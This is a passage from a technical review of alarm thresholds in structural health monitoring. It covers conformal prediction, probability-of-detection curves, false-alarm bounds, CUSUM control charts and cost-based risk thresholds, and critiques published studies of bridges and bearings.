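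The coverage guarantee for the prediction sets applies to the average over all four conditions. If the conditions are equally common, and the sets contain the true label for every bearing in the three faulty conditions but for only 60 per cent of healthy bearings, overall coverage is still 90 per cent.

The decision rule adds false alarms because it reports a fault whenever the set contains any fault label, even if the set also contains "normal". A healthy bearing can therefore cause a false alarm even when its true label is in the set.

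The paper's results show how large the problem can be. With α at 10 per cent, the sets contained on average between 3.0 and 3.8 of the four labels, depending on the network and the test. A bearing can avoid being called faulty only if its set has at most one label. For the network with the largest average, 3.84, no more than about 5 per cent of the sets can be that small. If a quarter of the bearings were healthy, at least 79 per cent of the healthy ones must have been called faulty, rather than 10 per cent. Mei and colleagues report coverage and set sizes but not the false-alarm rate.

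To fix this, the system should report a fault only when the set leaves out "normal", and it should judge that label against healthy readings alone. This rule is the same as Burger's limit, and its false-alarm guarantee holds as long as new healthy readings resemble the old ones.

### When conditions change

Mei and colleagues also present their method as robust to a change of machine. They trained networks on one test rig and applied them to another, where accuracy fell to between 24 and 36 per cent, close to guessing among four labels. Coverage still met its target, but they had set the limits using labelled data from the second rig. The experiment therefore shows that conformal prediction can give valid error bars for a poor model, but not whether coverage holds when the limits come from a different machine.

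In that case the guarantee can fail. Suppose a designer sets a limit of 1.645 on the index in the worked example, to give a PFA of 5 per cent, and the sensor then drifts upwards by half a standard deviation. The PFA rises to about 13 per cent without any damage. Unfamiliar weather probably had a similar effect at the bridge near Hamburg described earlier.

Researchers have tried to bound the error that such changes cause. *CRC-Screen* (2026) uses conformal risk control to screen orders for synthetic DNA, with a missed hazard as the loss. When new sequences differ from the calibration data, the guarantee needs an extra allowance based on the size of the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.19 to 0.44 when the researchers held out a whole biological family. With an allowance of that order, the worst-case miss rate could be well above a target of 5 per cent.

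Monitoring data also break the assumption because each reading resembles the one before it. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of space launchers, warns that conformal methods may become less accurate when new data differ from the calibration data. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) gives a similar warning for robot arms and lists correlated readings, worn hardware and sensor drift among the causes.

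The robot study reduces one part of the problem by treating each complete run of the robot as a single case, scored by its most unusual moment. A bridge engineer could do the same with each opening of the leaf. The highest scores from 400 openings are much closer to being independent than 400 consecutive readings would be, and the resulting PFA applies to a whole opening. The openings still have to cover the range of weather that the bridge will meet, because 400 summer openings can't guarantee the PFA in January.

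## Measuring how often the system misses damage or raises false alarms

Calculating a threshold requires a probability of detection (POD) and a probability of false alarm (PFA), and the examples so far have assumed values for both. Because the POD depends on the size of the crack, engineers test sensors on cracks of known length and estimate a curve that gives the POD at each length. They developed this method for handheld probes and must adapt it for sensors that stay in one place.

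### From signal to detection curve

In the standard method, a technician measures each of many cracked specimens once. An analyst plots the signal against crack length, often on logarithmic scales, and fits a straight line. The points scatter around the line with a standard deviation σ. At any length, the POD is the share of that scatter above the alarm threshold:

POD = 1 − Φ((threshold − average signal at that length) / σ),

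where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

Suppose the average signal is 1 + 0.5 × crack length in millimetres, the standard deviation σ is 1 and the threshold is 3. The average signal reaches the threshold at 4 mm, so the sensor finds half of all 4 mm cracks. To find 90 per cent of cracks of a given length, the average signal has to be 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold, which it reaches at 6.6 mm. Engineers call this length a90.

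Xia and colleagues illustrate the method with 40 cracks in bolt holes and a probe that induces electric currents in the metal. With a threshold of 3, a90 was 0.033 in the units of the example. The fitted line could be wrong because 40 cracks are a small sample, so the analyst also calculates a 95 per cent upper confidence bound on a90, written a90/95, which was 0.042. With 160 cracks, the estimate would stay almost the same and its uncertainty would roughly halve. The scatter around the line would not shrink, because it comes mostly from real differences between cracks.

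An inspection can miss cracks larger than a90/95, so Xia and colleagues go too far in describing it as the largest crack that an inspection might miss. If the POD at 0.042 is exactly 90 per cent, the inspection still misses one in ten cracks of that length.

Engineers can also start with the crack size they need to detect and calculate the threshold from it. In an example from the handbook hosted by AFGROW, a crack-growth program, a threshold of 165 gives a POD of 90 per cent for cracks 13 thousandths of an inch deep. The engineer then has to check whether the PFA at that threshold is tolerable.

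### Sensors that watch one crack grow

The standard method assumes that every point on the plot comes from a different crack. A permanent sensor measures the same crack repeatedly as it grows. If that crack happens to give a weak signal, all its readings will be weak.

Suppose 13 cracks have 20 readings each, all taken at about the same crack length. The signal has a standard deviation of 1 between cracks and 0.2 between repeated readings of one crack. The standard error of the average signal is then about 0.28. An analyst who treated the 260 readings as 260 separate cracks would calculate it as 0.06, and the resulting confidence bound would be far too optimistic.

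Xia and colleagues offer two remedies. The simpler one, size of damage at detection, records only each crack's length at the first inspection where the damage index exceeds the threshold. The probability of detection (POD) at a given length is then the share of cracks that the system would have detected by the time they grew that long.

In their first case study, 13 cracks set off the alarm at lengths from 4.35 to 6.50 mm, with an average of 5.43 mm and a standard deviation of 0.68 mm. If these lengths follow a bell curve, a90 is 5.43 + 1.28 × 0.68 = 6.3 mm. For the confidence bound, a90/95, the multiplier rises from 1.28 to 2.16 to allow for the small sample, which gives 6.9 mm.

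The other remedy, the random-parameter model, uses all the readings near the threshold. Each crack gets its own straight line, and the analyst estimates how the heights and slopes of these lines vary from crack to crack. For a new crack whose length differs by d from the average in the data, the standard deviation of the signal is

√(s₀² + d²s₁² + 2dρs₀s₁ + e²),

where s₀ is the spread of the heights, s₁ the spread of the slopes, ρ the correlation between height and slope, and e the scatter of readings around each line. This replaces σ in the standard formula. A computer draws thousands of plausible values for the unknown quantities, and the spread of the resulting POD curves gives the confidence bound.

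Xia and colleagues applied both methods to three kinds of sensor:

- Piezoelectric transducers send ultrasonic waves through the metal and pick up the changes that a crack causes. The specimens were beams resembling the frames of a helicopter cabin.
- Carbon nanotube patches change their electrical resistance when a crack opens beneath them. The specimens were aluminium bars, which a machine bent repeatedly, with a reading every 1,000 cycles.
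- Vacuum sensors have fine channels against the metal surface, and a crack lets air leak into them. The specimens were strips of aluminium-lithium alloy.

The table gives the results in millimetres. The range in the fourth column comes from fitting six different distributions to the lengths at detection.

| Sensor | Cracks | Size at detection, bell curve: a90 / a90/95 | a90/95 across six distributions | Random parameters: a90 / a90/95 |
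|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piezoelectric | 13 | 6.3 / 6.9 | 6.7 to 8.2 | 5.9 / 6.6 |
| Carbon nanotube | 19 | 1.4 / 1.7 | 1.6 to 6.9 | 1.2 / 1.4 |
| Vacuum | 10 | 2.3 / 3.0 | 3.0 to 4.5 | 2.2 / 2.4 |

The choice of distribution can matter more than the choice of method. For the nanotube patches, the bound of 6.9 mm comes from a distribution that fits poorly, but the bound depends on the shape of the upper tail, which 19 cracks are too few to determine. Xia and colleagues suggest using the distribution with the largest a90/95 among those consistent with the data, unless there is a physical reason to choose another.

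The random-parameter model gives smaller crack lengths at detection throughout, partly because it defines detection differently. It estimates the exact length at which each line crosses the threshold, whereas the simpler method uses the length at the next inspection. An owner who reads the sensors at intervals also finds a crack only at the next reading, so the simpler method's larger figures are closer to what that owner would experience. If readings in service are further apart than in the test, even those figures are too small.

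With only ten cracks in the vacuum data, the slopes varied so much that the fitted model, oddly, gave 1.7 per cent of cracks a signal that weakens as they grow. As a result, the lower confidence bound on the probability of detection (POD) peaks at 99 per cent near 3.1 mm and then declines. Xia and colleagues consider the random-parameter model more informative but harder to defend, because the analyst has to make so many choices. For most small tests, the simpler method with several distributions seems the safer starting point.

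Neither method can correct for conditions that the test left out. For example, a test on flat plates measures the POD only for flat plates. If an aircraft's sensors must work between −18 and 49°C, the test has to cover that range, and somebody has to show that the POD still holds after years of ageing, repairs and repainting.

### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

The table does not establish that nanotube patches are better than piezoelectric transducers. The experimenters supplied the thresholds, and Xia and colleagues did not establish that the probabilities of false alarm were equal. The specimens also differed, and the transducers can scan a large area, while a patch responds only to a crack beneath it.

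As with the POD at a single crack size, lowering the threshold can by itself make a90 look better. In the straight-line example, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 cuts a90 from 6.6 to 4.6 mm. The same change raises the PFA from 2.3 to 16 per cent if readings without a crack average 1, with the same standard deviation of 1.

The same problem affects comparisons between software and people. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, tested a neural network on 239 photographs of cracks whose lengths inspectors had marked on the steel. They counted a crack as found if the network's confidence exceeded 0.01, and fitted a curve suited to yes-or-no results:

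ln(odds of detection) = −1.890 + 0.858 × ln(length in mm).

This gives an a90 of about 117 mm. For a 37 mm crack, the POD is 77 per cent, compared with 50 and 56 per cent on two published curves for human inspectors. But at that threshold the network also marked something that was not a crack in 20 per cent of the photographs, and the comparison includes no false-alarm rate for the inspectors. Kompanets and colleagues accept the false detections because a person can easily discard them. The fair comparison is then between an inspector working alone and the network with its reviewer.

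The photographs may also make the network seem more accurate than it is. Inspectors had already found and marked these cracks, so the test contains none that people overlooked, and the marks may have helped the network detect the cracks.

A second curve from the same study shows that the network finds 47 per cent of 100 mm cracks at a resolution of 0.5 pixels per millimetre and 97 per cent at 17. Its POD therefore means little unless it is reported with the camera and distance, which determine the resolution.

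### How little a small test proves

Some buyers want to know only whether a system finds cracks of one critical size. According to AFGROW, the US Air Force prefers to estimate how the probability of detection varies with crack size, while NASA has used the fixed-size test to qualify suppliers' inspections. NASA usually requires 29 flawed specimens for this test, according to its guidance on testing with fewer specimens.

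If the true probability of detection (POD) were 90 per cent, the chance of finding all 29 flaws would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. Finding all 29 therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the POD is above 90 per cent. Twenty-nine is the smallest number of flaws that can show this, because with 28 the chance would be 5.2 per cent, just over the 5 per cent limit.

A system with a true POD of 95 per cent, comfortably above the requirement, would miss at least one flaw and fail the test more than three times in four. If the rules allow one miss, the test needs 46 flaws. Showing a POD of 99 per cent requires detecting 299 flaws without a miss. For permanent sensors, each trial also requires growing a new crack under a different sensor, because 29 readings of one crack count as roughly one trial.

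The probability of false alarm (PFA) is easier to test than the probability of missing damage, because healthy structures are plentiful. If n independent decisions on a healthy structure produce no false alarm, the 95 per cent upper bound on the PFA is about 3/n. The 3 appears because a PFA of 3/n would give no false alarms in n decisions about 5 per cent of the time. After 100 decisions without a false alarm, the PFA could still be 3 per cent. Koshti (2019) describes the exact binomial calculation for tests in which false alarms occur. With one false alarm in 100 decisions, the bound rises to 4.7 per cent.

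A year without a false alarm shows only that the long-run false alarm rate is probably below three a year, however often the system takes a reading.

Even this formula assumes that the decisions are independent. Three weeks of ten-minute readings give about 3,000 decisions, for which it would put the PFA below 0.1 per cent. But if the weather makes all the readings on one day rise and fall together, the owner has only 21 independent observations, one for each day. The chance of a false alarm on any given day could then be as high as 13 per cent.

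### Damage to whole structures

Growing 29 cracks in metal strips is feasible, but nobody will damage 29 bridges. Engineers therefore simulate the damage. *An approach to define the minimum detectable damage and the alarm thresholds*, a University of Bologna conference abstract, turns the POD curve into a figure for each part of a structure. The minimum detectable damage is the smallest damage to a given member that the system detects with a chosen POD at a chosen PFA. The procedure has four steps:

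1. Simulate the natural frequencies of the healthy structure over a year of temperatures, with measurement noise.
2. Compute a damage index for each set of frequencies and set the threshold to give the chosen PFA.
3. Weaken one member in the model and compute the share of readings above the threshold.
4. Increase the damage until that share reaches the chosen POD, then repeat for the other members.

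The researchers applied this to a steel truss bridge, with a probability of false alarm of 2.5 per cent and a probability of detection of 97.5 per cent. If the index followed bell curves of equal width with and without damage, damage would have to shift its average by 3.92 standard deviations to meet these targets. If each 1 per cent loss of stiffness in a member shifted the average by 0.2 standard deviations, the minimum detectable damage would be a stiffness loss of about 20 per cent.

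In *Reducing false alarms in structural health monitoring systems by exploiting time information*, Kamali, Quqa and colleagues (2024) simulated small damage by reducing the stiffness of one bar in a nine-bar truss by 10 per cent. They set the alarm threshold for a probability of false alarm (PFA) of 5 per cent. Only 52 per cent of the readings from the damaged truss exceeded the threshold, so the damage would have been missed in the other 48 per cent.

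Fernandez-Navamuel, Omella and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware damage identification in short-span bridges via physics-informed variational autoencoder*, allow the system to answer "uncertain". They simulated 1,200 states of a short bridge with five deck zones and two bearings. From the bridge's vibrations at five sensors, a neural network estimated the probability that each part had lost more than 20 per cent of its stiffness. Smaller losses change the natural frequencies by less than their typical error. The system reported damage above a probability of 90 per cent and no damage below 10 per cent:

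| True loss of stiffness | Reported sound | Uncertain | Reported damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 74.7% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| 20 to 30% | 4.9% | 76.0% | 19.1% |
| Over 30% | 0.2% | 23.3% | 76.5% |

Fernandez-Navamuel and colleagues report that the system wrongly classed 1.5 per cent of the significantly damaged parts as undamaged and 0.2 per cent of the others as damaged. It classed some parts as uncertain, so the rates of detection and false alarms also depend on whether the owner inspects those parts. If the owner inspects only the parts reported as damaged, the probability of detection is 60 per cent. Inspecting the uncertain parts as well raises it to 98.5 per cent, but also raises the probability of a false alarm to about 29 per cent. Many of the uncertain answers concern the ends of the deck, where damage barely affects the vibrations, so a better algorithm would not help much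 without more informative measurements.

The study was purely numerical and left out temperature. On a real bridge, ignoring temperature can make false alarms more frequent. Engineers damaged the Z24 motorway bridge in Switzerland in stages before its demolition in 1998. Kamali and colleagues deliberately did not correct for temperature, and set a threshold that 10 per cent of 2,379 readings from before the damage exceeded. Of 874 later readings, also from before the damage, 23 per cent exceeded it.

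After the damage programme began, 67 per cent of 854 readings exceeded the threshold. This figure averages over damage ranging from a pier lowered by 20 mm to ruptured steel tendons, so it is not a probability of detection (POD) for damage of any stated size. All the readings come from one bridge, so they provide little evidence of how detection would vary between bridges.

Xia and colleagues propose using physical models and past experiments to set prior distributions for the random-parameter model, then updating them with a test on a few real cracks. This can narrow the confidence bound considerably, but if the physical model is wrong, the narrower bound may be in the wrong place.

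### Learning from a similar machine

A machine that has never failed provides no faults for testing, but a similar machine may have failed already. In *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, Wang, Li and Shi (2026) trained a detector on one bearing's failure and tested it on another's. The bearings differed in type and load but ran on the same rig at the same speed. One run lasted about 17 minutes and the other about an hour, and the researchers used the last 40 seconds of each.

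The network received only the first 8 of those 40 seconds from the second bearing, when the bearing was still healthy. The researchers placed the start of its fault at 20 seconds. The network processed 0.05-second windows, starting every 0.01 seconds, and predicted whether the bearing would be faulty two seconds later.

The study compared five ways of training the network. The simplest used only data from the first bearing. Statistical matching made the features the network extracted from the two bearings similar on average, and adversarial training made it hard to tell which bearing a feature came from. The new method combined both and penalized the network for classifying known healthy data from the second bearing as faulty.

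To compare the detectors, Wang and colleagues calculate an expected cost per faulty window, with the cost of one missed window as the unit:

cost = κ × R × (1 − P) / P + (1 − R).

Here R is the recall, P is the precision and κ is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed window. The first term counts the false alarms that accompany the true ones, and the second counts the misses. The table gives averages over five training runs, and the last row adds a detector that always sounds the alarm:

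| Training | Recall | Precision | Cost per faulty window |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bearing only | 0.496 | 1.000 | 0.504 |
| Statistical matching | 0.519 | 0.963 | 0.481 + 0.020κ |
| Adversarial | 0.730 | 0.925 | 0.270 + 0.059κ |
| Adversarial and matching | 0.744 | 0.918 | 0.256 + 0.066κ |
| New method | 0.710 | 0.9997 | 0.290 + 0.0002κ |
| Alarm on every window | 1.000 | 0.67 | 0.50κ |

The added penalty nearly eliminated false alarms but caused a few more misses. By the formula, the new method costs less than its closest rival, adversarial training with matching, when κ is above 0.52, which means a missed window costs less than about 1.9 times as much as a false alarm.

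In most applications a miss costs far more than that, but this does not clearly favour the rival, because a permanent alarm beats both methods wherever the rival beats the new one. At a κ of 0.4, for example, the costs are 0.28 for the rival, 0.29 for the new method and 0.20 for the permanent alarm. The permanent alarm does so well because about two-thirds of the test windows are faulty, an unrealistically high share for a machine in service.

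The ranking changes with a realistic base rate. The precisions imply that the rival raises an alarm on about 13 per cent of healthy windows and the new method on about 0.04 per cent. Suppose only one window in 1,000 is faulty and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. The cost per faulty window is then about 0.29 times the cost of a miss for the new method and 1.6 times for the rival, so the rival is worse than having no alarm. The rival becomes cheaper only when a miss costs more than about 3,900 times as much as a false alarm.

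Wang and colleagues call their cost analysis illustrative, mainly because it counts windows. Real costs depend on when the first alarm sounds and on whether repeated alarms during one fault cost anything extra. A recall of 0.71 means the detector missed about 6 of the 20 seconds of faulty windows. It might have sounded 6 seconds late and then continuously, or immediately but intermittently. An owner who responds to the first alarm would value these very differently. A one-second disturbance in a healthy bearing could produce about 100 false alarms by this count but only one needless inspection. The analysis also uses average results and ignores variation between training runs.

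The evidence on missed faults is even weaker, because the five runs retrained the network on the same two bearings, and the test windows cover only one failure of the target machine. The healthy data also came from the final minute of that machine's life, under almost the same conditions as the test. Engineers would have to collect healthy data from a newly installed machine months or years before any fault, and the study did not test whether the near-perfect precision would last that long.

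## Deciding when to warn as data keep arriving

The thresholds calculated so far are for a single decision. A permanent monitoring system repeats the decision every day, or every few minutes, which changes the consequences of both kinds of error. False alarms accumulate, but damage missed today may still trigger an alarm tomorrow.

### From errors per decision to errors per year

In the earlier worked example, the damage index averages 0 for a healthy member and 2 for a damaged one, with a standard deviation of 1. The cheapest threshold for a single decision was 0.995, which gives a probability of false alarm (PFA) of 16 per cent. With one decision a day, a healthy member would produce about 58 false alarms a year, costing more than half a million at 10,000 each.

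More sensors and more frequent readings produce more false alarms. Even at a probability of false alarm (PFA) of 0.1 per cent, 100 sensors with one decision each per day would produce about 36 false alarms a year. With alarm limits three standard deviations either side of the average, a healthy structure gives one false alarm in 370 readings on average, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. That is about one a year with daily readings and 142 a year with readings every ten minutes.

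A miss, on the other hand, costs less than the 1,000,000 it cost in the single decision. Suppose that this loss of 1,000,000 builds up evenly over 100 days as a crack grows, so that each day of delay costs 10,000, and that a crack starts once in ten years on average. If readings are independent, a threshold of 0.995 detects the crack after 1.2 readings on average but costs about 580,000 a year, nearly all of it for false alarms. A threshold of 3 takes 6.3 readings on average but gives only one false alarm every two years, and the total cost is about 10,000 a year. A threshold of 3 is therefore close to the best for daily decisions about slow damage, although it cost more than twice as much as the best threshold in the single decision.

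The designer therefore has to know how quickly damage becomes dangerous. If a member can go from sound to collapsed between two readings, the second reading comes too late to correct a miss, and the full loss from that miss still applies.

### Waiting for several exceedances in a row

Persistence rules are a common way to reduce false alarms. They require several readings in a row to cross the threshold. With a threshold of 0.995 and independent readings, a single reading from a healthy member has a 16 per cent chance of crossing, while the chance that three given readings all cross is 0.4 per cent. For a damaged member, the chance falls from 84 per cent to about 60 per cent.

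The chance of detection drops to 60 per cent for any given three readings, but the rule can still catch the other 40 per cent of damage later, because each new reading starts another possible run of three. On average the rule takes 4.3 days to detect the damage and gives a false alarm every 290 days. A single-reading threshold of 2.70 gives false alarms equally often and detects the damage in 4.1 days on average. If the readings are independent and follow bell curves, the persistence rule is no better than a higher threshold.

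Requiring three exceedances before an alarm is mainly useful against brief disturbances that a normal distribution doesn't describe, such as electrical spikes. A spike of ten standard deviations crosses any reasonable threshold, but it can't produce three exceedances if it lasts for only one reading.

The rule works much less well against slow disturbances. Suppose unusual weather affects all three readings, giving any two of them a correlation of 0.8. The chance that all three cross 0.995 on a healthy member is then about 7.5 per cent, about 18 times the chance for independent readings. The designer should test a persistence rule on a long record from a healthy member, with the readings in their original order, instead of multiplying the probabilities for single readings. Spacing the readings further apart also helps, but it delays the warning further.

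### Control charts and cumulative sums

A persistence rule ignores how far each reading lies above or below the threshold. Some control charts, which engineers borrowed from factory quality control, make use of this. A control chart plots a statistic over time against limits based on healthy data. Chen, Chen and Lei (2026), in *A warping function-based control chart for detecting distributional changes in damage-sensitive features*, describe the main types in structural monitoring:

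- A Shewhart chart judges each reading, or the average of each group of readings, on its own. It is simple and effective for moderate or large changes.
- An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives a weight λ to the latest reading and 1 − λ to the previous average. It detects smaller changes.
- A Hotelling T² chart combines several features into one distance from normal, allowing for the correlations between them.

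The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence from successive readings. Starting from zero, the software computes

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + reading − k),

and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit h. The value k lies halfway between the healthy and damaged averages, so the sum tends to fall back to zero while the member is healthy and to climb once it is damaged. In the worked example k is 1. With h at about 2, readings of 1.7, 0.9, 2.3 and 2.2 give sums of 0.7, 0.6, 1.9 and 3.1, and the alarm sounds at the fourth reading. None of the four would have crossed a single-reading threshold of 2.70.

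| Alarm rule, one reading a day | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect damage |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 0.995 | 6 days | 1.2 days |
| Three in a row above 0.995 | 290 days | 4.3 days |
| One reading above 2.70 | 290 days | 4.1 days |
| CUSUM with k = 1 and h ≈ 2 | 290 days | 2.7 days |

The CUSUM chart's advantage grows when false alarms must be rarer. To limit 100 sensors to one false alarm a year, the designer needs a single-reading threshold of about 4.03, which detects the damage after 48 days on average. A CUSUM chart with the same false-alarm rate detects it after about five days.

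CUSUM is also much better at detecting small changes, though not large ones. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 readings between false alarms for a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 that watches for changes in both directions. Here is how it compares with three-sigma limits on single readings:

| Change in the average, in standard deviations | Readings to alarm, three-sigma limits | Readings to alarm, CUSUM |
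|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

### The trade between false alarms and delay

Designers of these charts usually measure performance by the average time to a false alarm and the delay between a change and its detection, instead of PFA and the probability of detection (POD). In an example from *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the data change at reading 200 and CUSUM raises the alarm at reading 212, a delay of 12 readings.

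Among all rules with at least a given average time to a false alarm, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay in detecting a change, a result that *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) credits to Moustakides. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure has the shortest average delay when the change comes after a long time in service. Both results assume that the designer knows the distribution of readings before and after the change. They also assume that the readings are independent, as *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) notes for CUSUM. A cumulative sum will pick up a warm week that raises every reading slightly, so the designer has to remove the effect of temperature first.

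When false alarms are rare, the detection delay is roughly the logarithm of the average time to a false alarm, divided by the information in each reading. For a change of δ standard deviations, that information is δ²/2. Doubling the average time to a false alarm adds only about a third of a reading to the delay if δ is 2, but 5.5 readings if δ is 0.5. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) similarly finds longer delays for fainter changes. When damage is faint, a better sensor may shorten the delay more than any adjustment of the alarm limit.

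SAS lists three ways to choose k and h: from the desired average run lengths, from error probabilities, or from costs. With the daily costs assumed above, the cheapest single-reading threshold costs about 10,000 a year. The cheapest CUSUM has h near 3.5 and costs about 4,000 a year. It gives a false alarm roughly every 15 years and has a detection time of about four days.

Sometimes the engineer has a more limited question, such as whether a particular member is damaged now, and can take extra readings to answer it. The sequential probability ratio test is designed for this. After each reading, the engineer multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the readings so far. If both error rates are to be 1 per cent, the engineer concludes that the member is damaged once the readings are 99 times as likely with damage as without, or that it is sound once they are 99 times as likely without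 damage as with it. Until then, the engineer keeps taking readings. In the worked example the test needs about three readings on average, whereas a test with a fixed number of readings would need six. CUSUM accumulates the same evidence, but instead of ending with a finding that the member is sound, it returns to zero and monitoring continues.

### Disturbances that pass and changes that last

Damage usually lasts, while many disturbances disappear after a few readings. Chen and colleagues designed a chart that uses this difference. They summarise each group of readings, such as a day's data, by its whole distribution instead of its average. They measure how far that distribution must be stretched or shifted to match a healthy reference, then rank the result against those of the other groups. A huge outlier and a modest one can have almost the same rank, so a single extreme value has little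 influence.

One simulation included four abnormal groups at positions 160 to 163 and a lasting change at 200. Ordinary limits gave false alarms at the abnormal groups. The new chart gave no alarm there and placed the change at exactly 200 when new data had a weight of 0.05, but with a weight of 0.30 the abnormal groups could trigger it too.

In a second simulation, waiting for more data made detection much more likely. When 7 per cent of the data came from an altered distribution, the chart detected the change in 25 per cent of runs with 30 groups of data after the change, and in 83 per cent of runs with 100. Chen and colleagues did not report the false-alarm rate alongside these detection rates, which makes them harder to interpret.

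They also applied the chart to 170 days of tension data from four pairs of cables on a Chinese cable-stayed bridge. It found a change in each pair's data, close to where they had seen one by eye. No inspection confirmed that any of the changes was damage, so the test shows only that the chart can find changes in real data.

The limits in that study allow one false alarm per 500 readings on each chart, and each cable pair needs two charts. The bridge has 84 pairs, according to Deng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *A robust deep learning-based damage identification approach for SHM considering missing data*. Daily readings on all of them would produce up to about 120 false alarms a year. A designer therefore has to decide first how many false alarms are acceptable for the whole bridge, then divide that number among the charts.

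### A threshold on forecast risk

A control chart detects that something has changed, but not whether the change is dangerous enough to close a bridge. Li and colleagues therefore forecast the risk of failure and recalculate the threshold at every decision. Thresholds that move with the data are not entirely new. *An CUSUM Test with Observation-Adjusted Control Limits in Change Detection* (2023), for example, adjusts the limit of a CUSUM chart to the observations. Li and colleagues choose the threshold by cost, in five steps:

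1. Update the belief about the structure. The belief is a probability distribution over the depth of a fatigue crack, the stresses on it, the properties of the steel and the depth at which the crack becomes critical.
2. Forecast the monitoring data. A statistical model separates past data into a level, a trend and repeating cycles, then generates many possible continuations.
3. Simulate scenarios. Each one starts from a crack drawn at random from the belief. At every future decision, the software records the predicted risk of failure over a set period, decides at random whether failure occurs, and otherwise lets the crack grow and updates the belief.
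4. Compare thresholds. A scenario costs one closure if the risk reaches the threshold before failure, the full cost of failure if failure comes first, and nothing if neither happens. The best threshold has the lowest average cost, with later costs discounted.
5. Close the bridge if today's predicted risk is at or above that threshold. Otherwise keep it open, collect new data and repeat.

The first step gives more weight to a measured average when it is based on more load cycles. Suppose the engineer estimates the average stress range at 20 MPa, with a standard deviation of 2 MPa, and individual cycles have a standard deviation of 10 MPa. If 100 new cycles average 24 MPa, the estimate rises to 23.2 MPa and its standard deviation falls to 0.9 MPa. The simulated crack then grows faster, because growth per cycle rises with roughly the cube of the stress range. Doubling the stress range makes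 a crack of the same depth grow about eight times as fast.

Three scenarios are enough to show how the fourth step works, with the rounded prices from the Swedish bridge of €4.3 million for a closure and €22.1 million for a failure:

| Scenario | Predicted risk at three decisions | Outcome if the bridge stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 3%, 9% | Fails |
| B | 1%, 3%, 4% | Survives |
| C | 1%, 2%, 2% | Survives |

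Without discounting, a threshold of 9 per cent closes the bridge only in scenario A and costs €1.4 million on average. A threshold of 3 per cent also closes it in B and costs €2.9 million. With a threshold above 9 per cent, the bridge fails in A and the average cost is €7.4 million. Every threshold above 4 and up to 9 per cent gives the same result, so the software needs to test only the risks it has recorded as thresholds. It can also reuse the same scenarios for every threshold, which makes the calculation fast enough for near real-time updates.

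A real calculation needs a very large number of scenarios. If the chance of failure is 6 in 10,000, 10,000 scenarios contain about six failures, and four or eight would not be surprising. The estimated cost of failure could therefore change considerably from one run to the next, and so could the best threshold, which depends on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their estimated costs may also be too low, because the method picks the lowest of many noisy estimates.

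### The Swedish truss

The Vänersborg dataset contains 64 bridge openings, and the crack appeared during the 58th. At that point, the best thresholds for the two gauges nearest the crack were about 6.2 in 10,000. For gauges far from the crack, the expected cost stayed low at any threshold above 8.3 in 10,000.

Li and colleagues report an expected cost of €1.287 million with the updated threshold and €3.31 million with a threshold fixed at the first decision. The updated threshold would trigger a warning in month 24, and the fixed one at least 50 months later.

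This is weak evidence that updating saves money on a real bridge. The calculation used later recorded openings in place of a forecast, so each update could draw on five more openings that no owner would yet have seen. The fixed threshold drew on later openings only once, when it was set. Both costs are also averages over scenarios from the researchers' own model, not recorded losses. Each is less than the price of one closure, which is possible if many scenarios end without a closure or if closures come late and are heavily discounted. Li and colleagues do not report how often either happened, so readers cannot check the saving.

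The more serious problem is that the member had already cracked. The existing alarm detected the crack during the bridge opening in which it grew, about two years before a warning in month 24 would have come. Leander and colleagues report that the owner has since strengthened the member and its counterpart on the other side, and plans to replace the bridge.

How the method updates its estimates helps explain this. The readings directly revise only the estimated average stress, and the crack depth is then calculated from the growth model. Old readings also count as much as new ones. If 10,000 past cycles averaged 20 MPa and the latest 100 average 30 MPa, the estimate rises only to 20.1 MPa. On a control chart of 100-cycle averages, the same change would be a jump of ten standard deviations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may adapt slowly to sudden damage, and that its stated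 uncertainty about the average stress shrinks even when the new data are abnormal. They suggest giving recent data more weight. Until someone tests that, an owner should use a control chart to detect sudden changes and the risk forecast only for slow fatigue.

The model also treats the failure of one member as the failure of the bridge. It assumes a critical crack depth of about 15 mm, and the real crack, which ran through a flange and part of a web, was probably deeper. The bridge did not collapse, yet the calculation assumes that every such failure causes ten deaths and requires a new bridge.

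### Why are the thresholds so low?

The reported thresholds are about 300 times lower than the 19.5 per cent break-even for a single choice, worked out earlier from the same prices. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The series of decisions accounts for part of it. An owner who can close the bridge later should compare closing now with waiting for one more interval. Waiting risks a failure but postpones the cost of the closure, and the discount factor of 0.9 per decision makes a postponed closure 10 per cent cheaper. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance of failure during that interval exceeds

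(0.1 × 4.3) / (22.1 − 0.9 × 4.3) = 2.4 per cent.

This is still nearly 40 times the reported threshold. At a risk of 6.2 in 10,000, waiting for one interval and then closing the bridge costs €3.9 million on average, less than the €4.3 million for closing it at once. Under the printed prices and formulas, issuing a warning at that risk cannot be the cheapest choice.

One possible explanation is that the software applied the discount factor of 0.9 per year rather than per decision. Waiting would then save much less. If decisions were about nine days apart, the break-even for an owner who must eventually close the bridge would be close to 6 in 10,000. But this is a guess, like the one-day closure considered earlier, and the paper's formulas apply the discount at every decision. Other owners should not copy the reported thresholds until somebody has reconciled them with the prices.

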